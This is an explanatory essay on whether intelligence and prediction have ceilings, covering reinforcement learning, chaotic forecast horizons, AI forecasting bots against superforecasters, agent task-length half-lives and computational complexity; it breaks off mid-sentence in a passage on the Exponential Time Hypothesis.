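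Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning, by Stockfish's estimate, by an average of only about two percentage points per position, but by more than five in a few positions. The researchers stress that their experiment offers no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not, since lowering the temperature only removes errors.

Averaging lowers accuracy when most people share the same mistake. If each of the 101 judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A model can still do well on such questions if it learns which people are reliable. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world. When the experts wrote mostly about what they knew, a model trained on enough of them answered almost every question correctly, even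 if each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who directed a film and another might know where that person was born, but neither could say where the film's director was born. A model trained on both kinds of fact answered 34% of these questions correctly, against 20% for a shortcut based on which answers were common. It answered more than 60% correctly when it could write out the intermediate step. This goes beyond voting, because the model combined facts from its sources to reach an answer that none of them contained. However, Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills.

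### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning changes what a model is trained to do. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts it with training on expert demonstrations, which makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning an expert wrote down. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training reinforces any reasoning that leads to a correct answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the method doesn't need human feedback if a computer can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming. The model gets no reward for repeating the pupils' common answer of 2/5, but it gets full reward for a correct answer even if no person has used its method.

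Reinforcement learning removes the reason to copy human mistakes, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after this training by counting the problems they solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but fewer when k was large. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. The results suggest that training made correct solutions more frequent, but that the original models could already find them. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did add new ways of reasoning.

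*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied why reinforcement learning improved a model with four billion parameters. The training raised the model's success rate on 120 problems from a mathematics competition from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two preferred different ones. Replacing only about 4% of the tokens this way raised the original model's success rate to 18.4%. Forcing only the first word to be "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised it to 13.2%.

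A few tokens can change a whole solution because the rest builds on them. With the replacements, the original model's solutions became nearly twice as long. Reinforcement learning had improved the model's typical attempt but narrowed the range of approaches it tried. The mixture kept more of the original model's variety, and given 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

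*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can take a model beyond its original abilities. The order could plausibly matter because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward on it and has nothing to reinforce, but practice on easier problems may bring it to the point where it occasionally succeeds. If so, the original model's abilities limit where training can begin, and a long enough sequence of problems could lead well past them. Results from a single round of training on a small model can't rule that out.

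## How much of the future can be predicted, and how close do people come?

The next word of a text already exists when a language model tries to predict it, but next month's weather and the result of the next election don't exist yet. Physics limits what any predictor can know about such events, however intelligent it is.

### Laplace's demon

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, later called Laplace's demon, that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. It could calculate the future movements of planets and atoms, and for it "nothing would be uncertain". If the universe follows exact laws, which scholars still dispute, none of the demon's predictions would have irreducible error.

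Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, ask how well a physical version of the demon would do. They allow it unlimited memory and computing power, but it has to measure the world, and its measurements contain errors. These errors often hardly matter, because a nearly correct measurement gives a nearly correct forecast. In a chaotic system, exact knowledge of the present would still give exact knowledge of the future, but small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast based on approximate measurements stays approximately correct only for a while.

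The demon can reduce its errors but can't remove them. Every instrument has finite precision, every computer rounds its numbers, and something outside the system always disturbs it a little. At the smallest scales, heat and quantum effects add more uncertainty.

### The forecast horizon

How long a forecast lasts depends on how fast its errors grow. Suppose the error starts at size δ₀ and after time t has grown to δ₀e^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerated size Δ. Setting δ₀e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

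T = ln(Δ ÷ δ₀) ÷ λ.

Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides δ₀ by 1,000, which adds ln(1,000) ÷ λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon. The next thousandfold improvement adds the same amount, though it is probably much harder to achieve.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives the example of an object whose position, in metres, changes once a second. Each new position is the square of the old one, minus 1.9. An object that starts at 0.5 moves to −1.65, then to about 0.82, and keeps jumping around without ever repeating. If the first measurement is wrong by one ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom, the forecast stays within 50% of the true position for 49 seconds. Making the measurement a million times more accurate extends this to 74 seconds.

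Those two results imply that λ is about 0.55, so the error doubles about every 1.25 seconds. The paper treats the Planck length, about 10^25 times smaller than an atom, as the finest measurement that physics allows. With that λ, the formula predicts that measuring this precisely would extend the horizon to about 153 seconds, and the paper's simulation gave 154.

Other chaotic systems have longer horizons. In the paper's simulation of three bodies attracting one another by gravity, the same improvement extended the horizon from 1,865 seconds to 10,394. The length of the horizon depends on λ, so proving that a system is chaotic doesn't show that its horizon is short by human standards.

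### Pinball and the weather

A pinball's path can be predicted only a very short time ahead, because round bumpers magnify errors. Suppose the bumpers have a radius of 2 centimetres and stand 4 centimetres apart, and ignore the size of the ball. If the ball is off its predicted path by a small distance ε, it hits the bumper where the surface faces a slightly different way, and leaves at an angle that is wrong by 2ε divided by the radius. Over the 4 centimetres to the next bumper, which is twice the radius, this adds 4ε to the original ε, so each bounce multiplies the error by about five.

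If a measurement of a pinball's position is off by the width of an atom, the error grows to the width of a bumper in about 12 bounces, and after that nobody can predict which bumper the ball will hit next. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

Yet people are nowhere near this limit. Someone who can judge the ball's path to the nearest millimetre can predict about two bounces, while a machine that measured it to the nearest ten-thousandth of a millimetre could predict eight. Measuring 10,000 times more precisely brings steeply diminishing returns, but it still lets the machine predict four times as far.

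The weather is the best-known chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson write that simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess based on a place's historical averages. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that puts the limit on local forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however much data forecasters collect. If both figures are right, forecasters in 2023 could still have hoped to extend their forecasts by about five days.

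If errors of every size grow at the same rate, as in the horizon formula, a good enough first measurement can give any horizon. The atmosphere has a fixed cap because small disturbances such as gusts develop much faster than large ones such as storm fronts. As a toy example, suppose an error takes 7.5 days to grow from a tenth of the tolerated size to the full size, an error ten times smaller takes half that time to grow tenfold, and so on. The horizon is then 7.5 + 3.75 + 1.875 + … days, which never exceeds 15 however small the first error is.

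AI weather models learn from records of past weather instead of simulating the physics. According to an opinion piece in the Miami Herald, they do the same job as the older methods at lower cost on normal days, but climate change is producing weather unlike anything in their training data. Like the older methods, they start from imperfect measurements of today's atmosphere, so the same limit applies to their forecasts.

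Beyond the prediction horizon, the best possible predictor can only predict averages, such as how often it rains in March. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably. They also report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies tiny disturbances into different decisions, but Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important parts of human behaviour are unpredictable for this reason, which would make politics unpredictable too.

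### From unpredictability to a ceiling

Several writers have concluded from such limits that intelligence has a ceiling. Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes at length, compares prediction to machining, where no workshop can cut metal with infinite precision. He argues that far enough ahead, "things become too misty to compute any more", and more computing power doesn't help. Because decisions rely on predictions, he infers that decisions have a limit too.

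*Limits of the Technological Singularity* suggests that machines with vastly more computing power may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. That doesn't follow from the simulations, which show that a forecaster gains little by improving measurements already accurate to the width of an atom. People forecast most things from far rougher information, and may not make full use of it.

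Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, reaches a limit by another route. He treats prediction as Bayesian inference, in which a predictor starts with a degree of belief and revises it in the light of data. Suppose an analyst gives a coup a 20% chance, then receives a report that is three times as likely to appear if a coup is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule raises the chance to

(0.2 × 3) ÷ (0.2 × 3 + 0.8) = 43%.

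A cleverer analyst who starts with the same belief and reads the same report can't justify a higher figure. Benthall lists four ways to predict better: calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start with better beliefs, or get better data. Accuracy can't improve beyond a perfect calculation, and the hardware limits speed. A predictor can't improve its starting beliefs by thinking, because they are defined as what it believed before seeing any data. Only the data have no fixed limit, and collecting them means dealing with the outside world.

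Benthall argued that a program can't make itself vastly better at prediction just by rewriting its own code. He wasn't trying to show that people are near the limit, and his model leaves out much of what makes forecasting hard. Applying Bayes' rule, for example, requires already knowing that the report is three times as likely before a coup. Analysts have to estimate that figure from what they know about the country, its army and whoever wrote the report, and they may differ enormously in how well they do it.

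Heylighen (2026) makes a more recent version of the argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance in chess, programming and theorem proving, but he expects diminishing returns when it is applied to societies, markets and ecosystems, because reliable information runs out. For example, crime statistics can show roughly when and where crimes are likely, but no system could predict which person will commit which crime at which moment.

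Narayanan and Kapoor added the testable claim that people are already near the limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought this would hold particularly for teams of people, and especially for teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

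### How far ahead people can see

It once seemed clear that nobody could forecast politics any better than people already did. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting long-term political and economic forecasts from experts, and found them no more accurate than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, concluded that the task was impossible. They argued that nobody could have predicted the twentieth century, because its course depended on the sex of the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

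Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project asked about events much nearer in time, such as whether Greece would still belong to the European Union on a date some months ahead. On these questions some people did far better than others. The project scored forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, then adds the results for "yes" and "no". A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and a completely confident forecast that turns out wrong scores 2.

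At the end of the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, had a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others. A forecaster would score 0.25 by always giving the actual outcome a probability of 65%, and 0.37 by always giving it 57%. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which is equivalent to always giving the actual outcome 81%. Some of this improvement may have come from easier questions, since Brier scores depend on how predictable the events are.

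Sotala also reports that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before an event than other participants were at 100 days. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* gives 60 days rather than 100. In either case, the superforecasters were more accurate even when forecasting at least three times as far ahead.

Ordinary participants probably did worse than superforecasters mainly because they made poor use of information they could have had. Superforecasters had no special access to information and seldom had special expertise in the subject. Chaos alone can't easily explain the difference. If every participant's errors grew at the same exponential rate, tripling the horizon would take far better information about the present. A forecaster whose initial errors were a tenth of the tolerated size would have to reduce them to a thousandth of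 that size, because ln(1,000) is three times ln(10).

These results support Sotala's reply to Lawrence that people aren't necessarily near the limit just because one exists. He notes that at least some superforecasters worked on their predictions for only a few hours a day, so they can't have considered vastly more factors than everyone else. One of them, Bill Flack, had to estimate whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find the poison polonium. Because polonium decays quickly, he first checked whether anyone could still detect it years after a death. Then he listed the ways it could have got there. Israel or Arafat's Palestinian enemies might have poisoned him, or somebody might have contaminated the body afterwards to incriminate Israel. Each possibility made a positive result more likely.

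In 2016 Sotala suggested that an AI could investigate many such possibilities at once and combine them in a larger simulation than any person can hold in mind. Companies now sell systems that do at least the first part. In July 2026 Scott Alexander tried one for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asking it whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system ran several subordinate programs to research parts of the question, cited 212 sources, and after five minutes gave a probability of 7%, at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave between 5% and 10%.

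### AI against the best forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. Its version of the Brier score is half as large as Tetlock's, so always saying 50% scores 0.25. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. AI was improving by about 0.016 points a year, which suggested that it would draw level in late 2026. But in a February 2026 survey, described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would beat their score by 2028.

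AI seems to have caught up somewhat earlier than the trend suggested. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system was Cassi AI's. If it were truly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, which often require judgement about one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

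The comparison has a serious weakness, which the institute acknowledges. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the AI systems and the people answered different questions, and it had to adjust statistically for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions. Superforecasters usually rely heavily on discussion and updating, and in the Good Judgment Project teams did better than individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor had specifically mentioned teams.

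Good Judgment also questioned whether the AI systems were making forecasts of their own. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw, so it was mostly repeating them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench against the prices provided with the questions. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none reliably beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

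A fresher comparison comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, where a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best AI bots. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, and the bots couldn't see their answers. For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", Metaculus calculates the bots' score as

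100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The table converts the average scores into the probability the bots typically gave to what happened, as a fraction of the probability the professionals gave.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability relative to professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
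| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The bots had almost closed the gap by the spring. The summer result, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), was very close to a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

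Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. Metaculus users had estimated a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup. One did, and others came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours on it. The Hindustan Times notes that the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. A single cup also has only about fifty questions, so luck can play a large part in the results.

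So far Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held. AI has overtaken most human forecasters, but it hasn't meaningfully outperformed a team of skilled professionals. But the bots were far behind a year earlier, and it is much harder for the prediction to hold once they have caught up. Alexander thinks the next year will give a good idea of whether AI stops at the level of the best humans, and the next two years should settle it.

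### What a tie would show

A tie between AI and human forecasters could mean that both have reached the limit for the available data, or that AI is level with people for a season or two on its way to much better forecasts. The Metaculus results can't yet distinguish these possibilities. The bots improved by only about one point between spring and summer, after improving by almost 19 over the previous year. This may be the start of a plateau, but the 95% confidence interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so a considerable improvement could have gone undetected.

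How often two forecasters disagree is a better clue than their scores to whether they are predicting as well as possible. Two forecasters who made the best possible use of the same data would give the same answer to every question. If two forecasters have equal scores but often disagree, at least one of them could do better with the information they have between them.

The Brier score shows how much averaging forecasts that disagree can improve accuracy. Suppose one forecaster says 60% and another says 80%. On ForecastBench's version of the score, where lower is better, they get 0.16 and 0.04 if the event happens, and 0.36 and 0.64 if it doesn't. Their average score is therefore 0.10 or 0.50. A forecast of 70% gets 0.09 or 0.49, which is 0.01 better either way. If the two disagreed this much on every question, averaging their forecasts would gain half of the 0.02 points that once separated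 GPT-4.5 from the superforecasters.

Metaculus found that in spring 2026, a team of the two highest-ranked bots outperformed the top bot alone, so the top bot had not reached the limit of what could be predicted. Teams of up to ten did about equally well, and larger ones did worse as weaker bots joined.

However, agreement doesn't prove that forecasters are at a limit, since they may agree because they rely on the same sources. The three forecasts about colds were close, but they could all be wrong for the same reason. AI bots are trained on human writing, and they use the same news as people and often the same market prices. Human forecasters also increasingly use AI for their research.

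In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026), Alexander reports that leading human and AI forecasters have shared a mistake about AI itself, underestimating its progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one in November. One unlikely event is weak evidence of bad forecasting, but the errors have repeatedly been in the same direction. Some AI experts did better by extrapolating from how models improve with scale, so at least some of the progress was predictable at the time.

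The contests also cover only some kinds of forecasting. Most of their questions resolve within months, and they ask what will happen, not what would happen if a government changed its policy. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters. The limits on accuracy may differ greatly between kinds of question, and AI and people may not be equally close to each limit.

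### Steering instead of forecasting

Even when nobody can improve a forecast, a more capable agent may not need it. A skilled pinball player can't predict where the ball will be after 20 bounces any better than a beginner. Instead, the player waits until the ball is near the flippers, predicts its path for the next fraction of a second, and hits it back up the table.

The example of the object whose position changes every second shows how much easier this can be. Suppose an agent wants to keep the object within 10 centimetres of a planned path for a minute. If it could measure the object's position only once, at the start, it would have to know that position to within about 4 × 10^−16 metres, less than the width of a proton. Now suppose the agent can repeatedly measure the object as it moves and push it back to within a millimetre of the path. At the average rate of growth, a one-millimetre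 error takes about eight seconds to reach 10 centimetres. Errors sometimes grow faster, but never by more than a factor of about four in a second, so a correction every three seconds is enough.

Correcting errors still requires prediction, but only as far ahead as the next correction. An agent that senses and acts faster can therefore control more chaotic systems, even if its long-range forecasts are no better than anyone else's. Smith speculates that AI may learn to control phenomena too complicated for any simple law, possibly including plasmas and turbulent air. Forecasting contests could not measure such a gain in ability.

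Living things depend on this kind of control. Heylighen cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who described pursuing a goal as keeping many interacting variables within acceptable limits. Animals look for water when they are thirsty and flee when a twig cracks, without having foreseen the drought or the predator. Heylighen thinks no AI could carry out a plan to eliminate every obstacle in its way, because it could never finish listing them. His examples include hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds. But the animals in his account never make such a list, and an AI wouldn't have to either if it could deal with each obstacle as it appeared.

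Even an unexpected event may have predictable consequences. Sotala quotes Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner, who have no evidence that superforecasters could have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001. But they think superforecasters could have forecast much of what came next, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. A government that failed to predict the attacks could still have used those forecasts to choose its response.

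This approach works only if there is time to notice an error and a way to correct it. A pinball player who looks away for a second may lose the ball, and an investor can't take back money from a company that has already failed. People and machines still have to rely on the forecast they have when they make an irreversible decision, such as whether to start a war.

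## Do ever smaller errors keep paying?

Getting a decision right the first time matters more when nobody can undo it. How much more depends on the task, because the same reduction in errors can be worth almost nothing or a great deal.

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions, and each round of improvement halves its error rate. If it starts by guessing, with 50% accuracy, the first halving adds 25 correct answers per hundred questions, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, which brings its accuracy to 93.75%. All later halvings together can add at most 6.25 more. If each halving also takes more resources than the one before, returns diminish steeply, and a machine might achieve little more than people do even if it is far more accurate.

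This conclusion depends partly on where the system starts. Suppose a key is in one of sixteen drawers, and each clue rules out half of the remaining drawers. The chance of opening the right drawer first rises from 6.25% to 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100%, so each clue adds twice as much as the one before. A system that is still usually wrong can therefore have growing returns for some time. Systems doing research may usually be in this position, since most first ideas fail.

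### When every step has to succeed

Accuracy on single questions is also a poor guide to performance on long tasks. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each step fails with probability e regardless of what happened before, the chance of finishing is (1 − e)^n. That chance is 50% when n is about 0.69 ÷ e, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps in a task that can be finished half the time.

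| Errors per step | Success on a single step | Success on 100 steps | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 1% | 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

The last improvement in the table barely changes the success rate on a single step, but it makes tasks of almost 7,000 steps possible. On a 100-step task, the returns first grow and then diminish. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate by 54 percentage points, while cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% adds only nine. Lowering the error rate therefore remains useful only as long as there are longer tasks worth doing.

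People rely on very accurate recognition without noticing it. Someone who misidentified one everyday object in a hundred would score 99% on a test of naming chairs and pencils, but would struggle to cook a meal safely.

### The half-life of an AI agent

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a paper from the research organisation METR, estimated the length of task that each AI system can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a person. This 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

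Toby Ord of Oxford University proposed a simple explanation. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an AI agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying at any moment. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

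The model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for it. The measured one was 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

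If the model is right, progress on long tasks comes from very small gains on short ones. An agent with a half-life of one hour fails 1.1% of tasks that take a person a minute, and one with a half-life of two hours fails 0.6%. A test of one-minute tasks would barely distinguish them.

Ord's explanation assumes that a task consists of many steps, that failures are independent, and that one failed step ruins the whole task. Real errors may not fit these assumptions. If an agent fails 1% of steps independently, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks. But if all its failures come from misunderstanding 1% of tasks at the outset, it completes 99% of them, even though its error rate per step is the same. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors also does better, completing as many tasks as one that errs on 0.1% of steps and repairs none.

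Human results already fitted the model badly in 2025. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the formula predicts 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, apparently by halving the success rate each time the length doubles.) Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes.

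### Failure rates that fall during a task

In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) tested the half-life model by letting the failure rate change as a task goes on. His version, known as the Weibull distribution, gives the chance of success as

2^(−(t/T)^k).

This is Ord's model when k is 1. If k is below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI system he tested, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and a value of about 0.37 for people. The table shows what different values of k imply for agents with the same 50% horizon.

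| Length of task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The bottom right figure agrees with people's results on twelve-hour tasks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that AI agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. He noted that k had stayed around 0.6 as AI systems improved, so their progress had come from lower failure rates overall rather than from a change in how those rates fall during a task.

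Reducing errors lengthens the 50% horizon even more when the failure rate falls over the course of a task. In Ord's original model, where the rate is constant, halving it doubles the horizon. With k at 0.6, halving the rate at every point in the task makes the horizon about 3.2 times as long.

But a low k doesn't necessarily mean that an agent repairs its mistakes. Suppose half of a group has a half-life of one hour and the other half has a half-life of ten hours. Together they complete 25% of ten-hour tasks and 12.5% of twenty-hour tasks. If they all had the same half-life, doubling the task length would square the success rate, from 25% to about 6%. The group's failure rate falls over time because the weaker members fail early, even though nobody improves during a task. As Ord pointed out in 2025, mixing easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern in a single AI system's results.

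The data also can't show how long a task agents can complete with very high reliability. Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit about equally well, but they differ greatly for very short tasks. Ord reports that the 99% horizon on Hamilton's curve is a twentieth as long as on METR's. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds under Ord's original model and three seconds under Hamilton's with k at 0.6. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at such high reliability would take more than 10,000 tasks.

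### When the best predictor takes the prize

In a competition, the reward for accuracy depends on how accurate rivals are. In the earlier example of contracts on rain, the true chance of rain is 70%. Suppose other traders have already pushed the price to 69 cents. A trader who also estimates 69% has no reason to trade and earns nothing, even though that estimate is only about 0.0003 bits worse than the best possible one. A trader who estimates 70% buys and earns an average of one cent per contract. The entire profit comes from the last percentage point, though getting from 50% to 69% may have taken years of study.

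The profit is small and uncertain, though. Each day the trader either gains 31 cents or loses 69, and the expected profit would take about 8,400 days of independent weather to reach twice its typical random variation. A fee of one cent per contract would eliminate the expected profit. Buying also tends to raise the price, which reduces the advantage. A slight edge therefore pays best where someone can use it many times at low cost, as automated trading firms can.

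Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives other examples of small advantages with large effects. A horse that wins a race by a fraction of a second still earns its owner the whole prize. Going by their ratings, the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If every game had a winner, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches, because Carlsen would need to win at least three games. Shipping companies often make a profit of only a few per cent of revenue. One with a 3% margin that cut its costs by 1% would increase its profit by nearly a third.

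Small advantages can also compound. Gwern mentions the idea that a scientist's output is the product of factors such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. If there were five such factors, a scientist who was 10% higher on each would produce 61% more.

Some of these payoffs only move money from one person to another. The trader's cent comes from whoever sold the contract, and a horse can win a race only if the others lose. A slightly better predictor could become very rich this way without producing much that is new. The shipping company's savings are different because they come from doing the same work with less fuel and labour.

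### Does complexity limit intelligence?

Some sceptics accept that accuracy is valuable but argue that further gains will require too much computing power. Computational complexity theory studies how the time a computer needs to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If that time grows exponentially for difficult problems, enormous increases in computing power may produce only modest increases in what a machine can do.

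A January 2018 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy applied this idea to machines that design better machines. It used computer chess as a model, where ratings had risen in a straight line while computing power grew exponentially. Suppose machine design is similar, and a machine's intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to log(I). Over a long time T, it grows roughly like T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

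Suppose intelligence starts at 2.7 units and grows at a rate equal to its natural logarithm, which is initially one unit a year. It reaches about 500 units after 100 years and about 7,800 after 1,000 years. If growth started at the same rate but were proportional to intelligence, intelligence would reach about 26 million billion units after 100 years. The post's author thought the slower pattern was very plausible for machine design but added that "we can't know for sure".

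*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) applies the difference between diminishing returns and a ceiling to self-improving machines. The AI researcher Toby Walsh had argued that a machine might improve itself forever and still remain below some bound. Knowing that each improvement is smaller than the last isn't enough to tell whether there is such a bound. Improvements of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never total more than 2, but the total of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any number. Even so, that total takes more than 12,000 improvements to reach 10.

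Pinker argued that faster thinking helps less than it seems because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Aaronson imagined an AI that thought like Einstein but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. Pinker replied that a thousandfold speed-up would be "a rounding error" in the time needed to search the possible theories. If the number of theories doubles with each additional bit of length, searching a thousand times faster lets a machine consider theories only about ten bits longer.

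Aaronson objected that Pinker had changed the example. The imagined AI already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, so it wouldn't be searching blindly. In the earlier example, where a machine considers 30 options at every step, making it a thousand times faster lets it search only two steps further. If good judgement narrows the options to three, the same speed-up adds six steps. The judgement itself adds far more, since a machine with enough time to search ten steps with 30 options could search 31 steps with three. This supports Pinker's view that the quality of a search matters more than its speed, but it also means that better pattern recognition can bring very large gains.

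Pinker also argued that making scientists think a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster, because particle accelerators and clinical trials take time to produce data. This objection doesn't depend on complexity. Aaronson had partly allowed for it, since his imagined Einstein would have to wait what felt like a very long time for experimental results.

Gwern's essay takes apart the general argument from complexity. The argument assumes that intelligent agents mostly face problems for which every known method becomes impossibly slow as they grow. It then infers that even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and that slightly larger problems bring only slightly larger rewards. The examples of trading and chess count against the last step. Gwern also rejects the earlier ones, for several reasons:

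- Complexity results usually concern the hardest cases and exact solutions. Finding the shortest route through many cities is famously hard in general, but researchers have found the exact answer for a case with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1.9 million places that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.
- Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ greatly in speed, hardware and the quality of their shortcuts.
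- An agent can often change the problem. A warehouse robot that sees badly can follow barcodes on the floor.

These replies work well against the claim that complexity puts a ceiling near the human level, because the same mathematics limits people. They don't show that any particular machine will become much more capable. Some fields also still need exact solutions. A delivery company can use near-optimal routes, but a proof or a cryptographic key that is almost right is usually useless.

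Gwern was answering Ramez Naam, who had given a numerical version of the argument. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design a mind only √2 times as intelligent as those designers, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replied that the AI could copy itself to get a successor 100% as intelligent, and that it could also use more computing power for the next design instead of the same amount each time.

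### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many researchers believed that a well-known problem called 3-SAT required exponential time. In 3-SAT, a computer gets a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and has to determine whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. With n variables there are 2^n assignments, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed c above zero. Better algorithms could then reduce the exponent, but not below cn.

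On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation that AI had found. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes about

2^(O(n log log n ÷ √log n))

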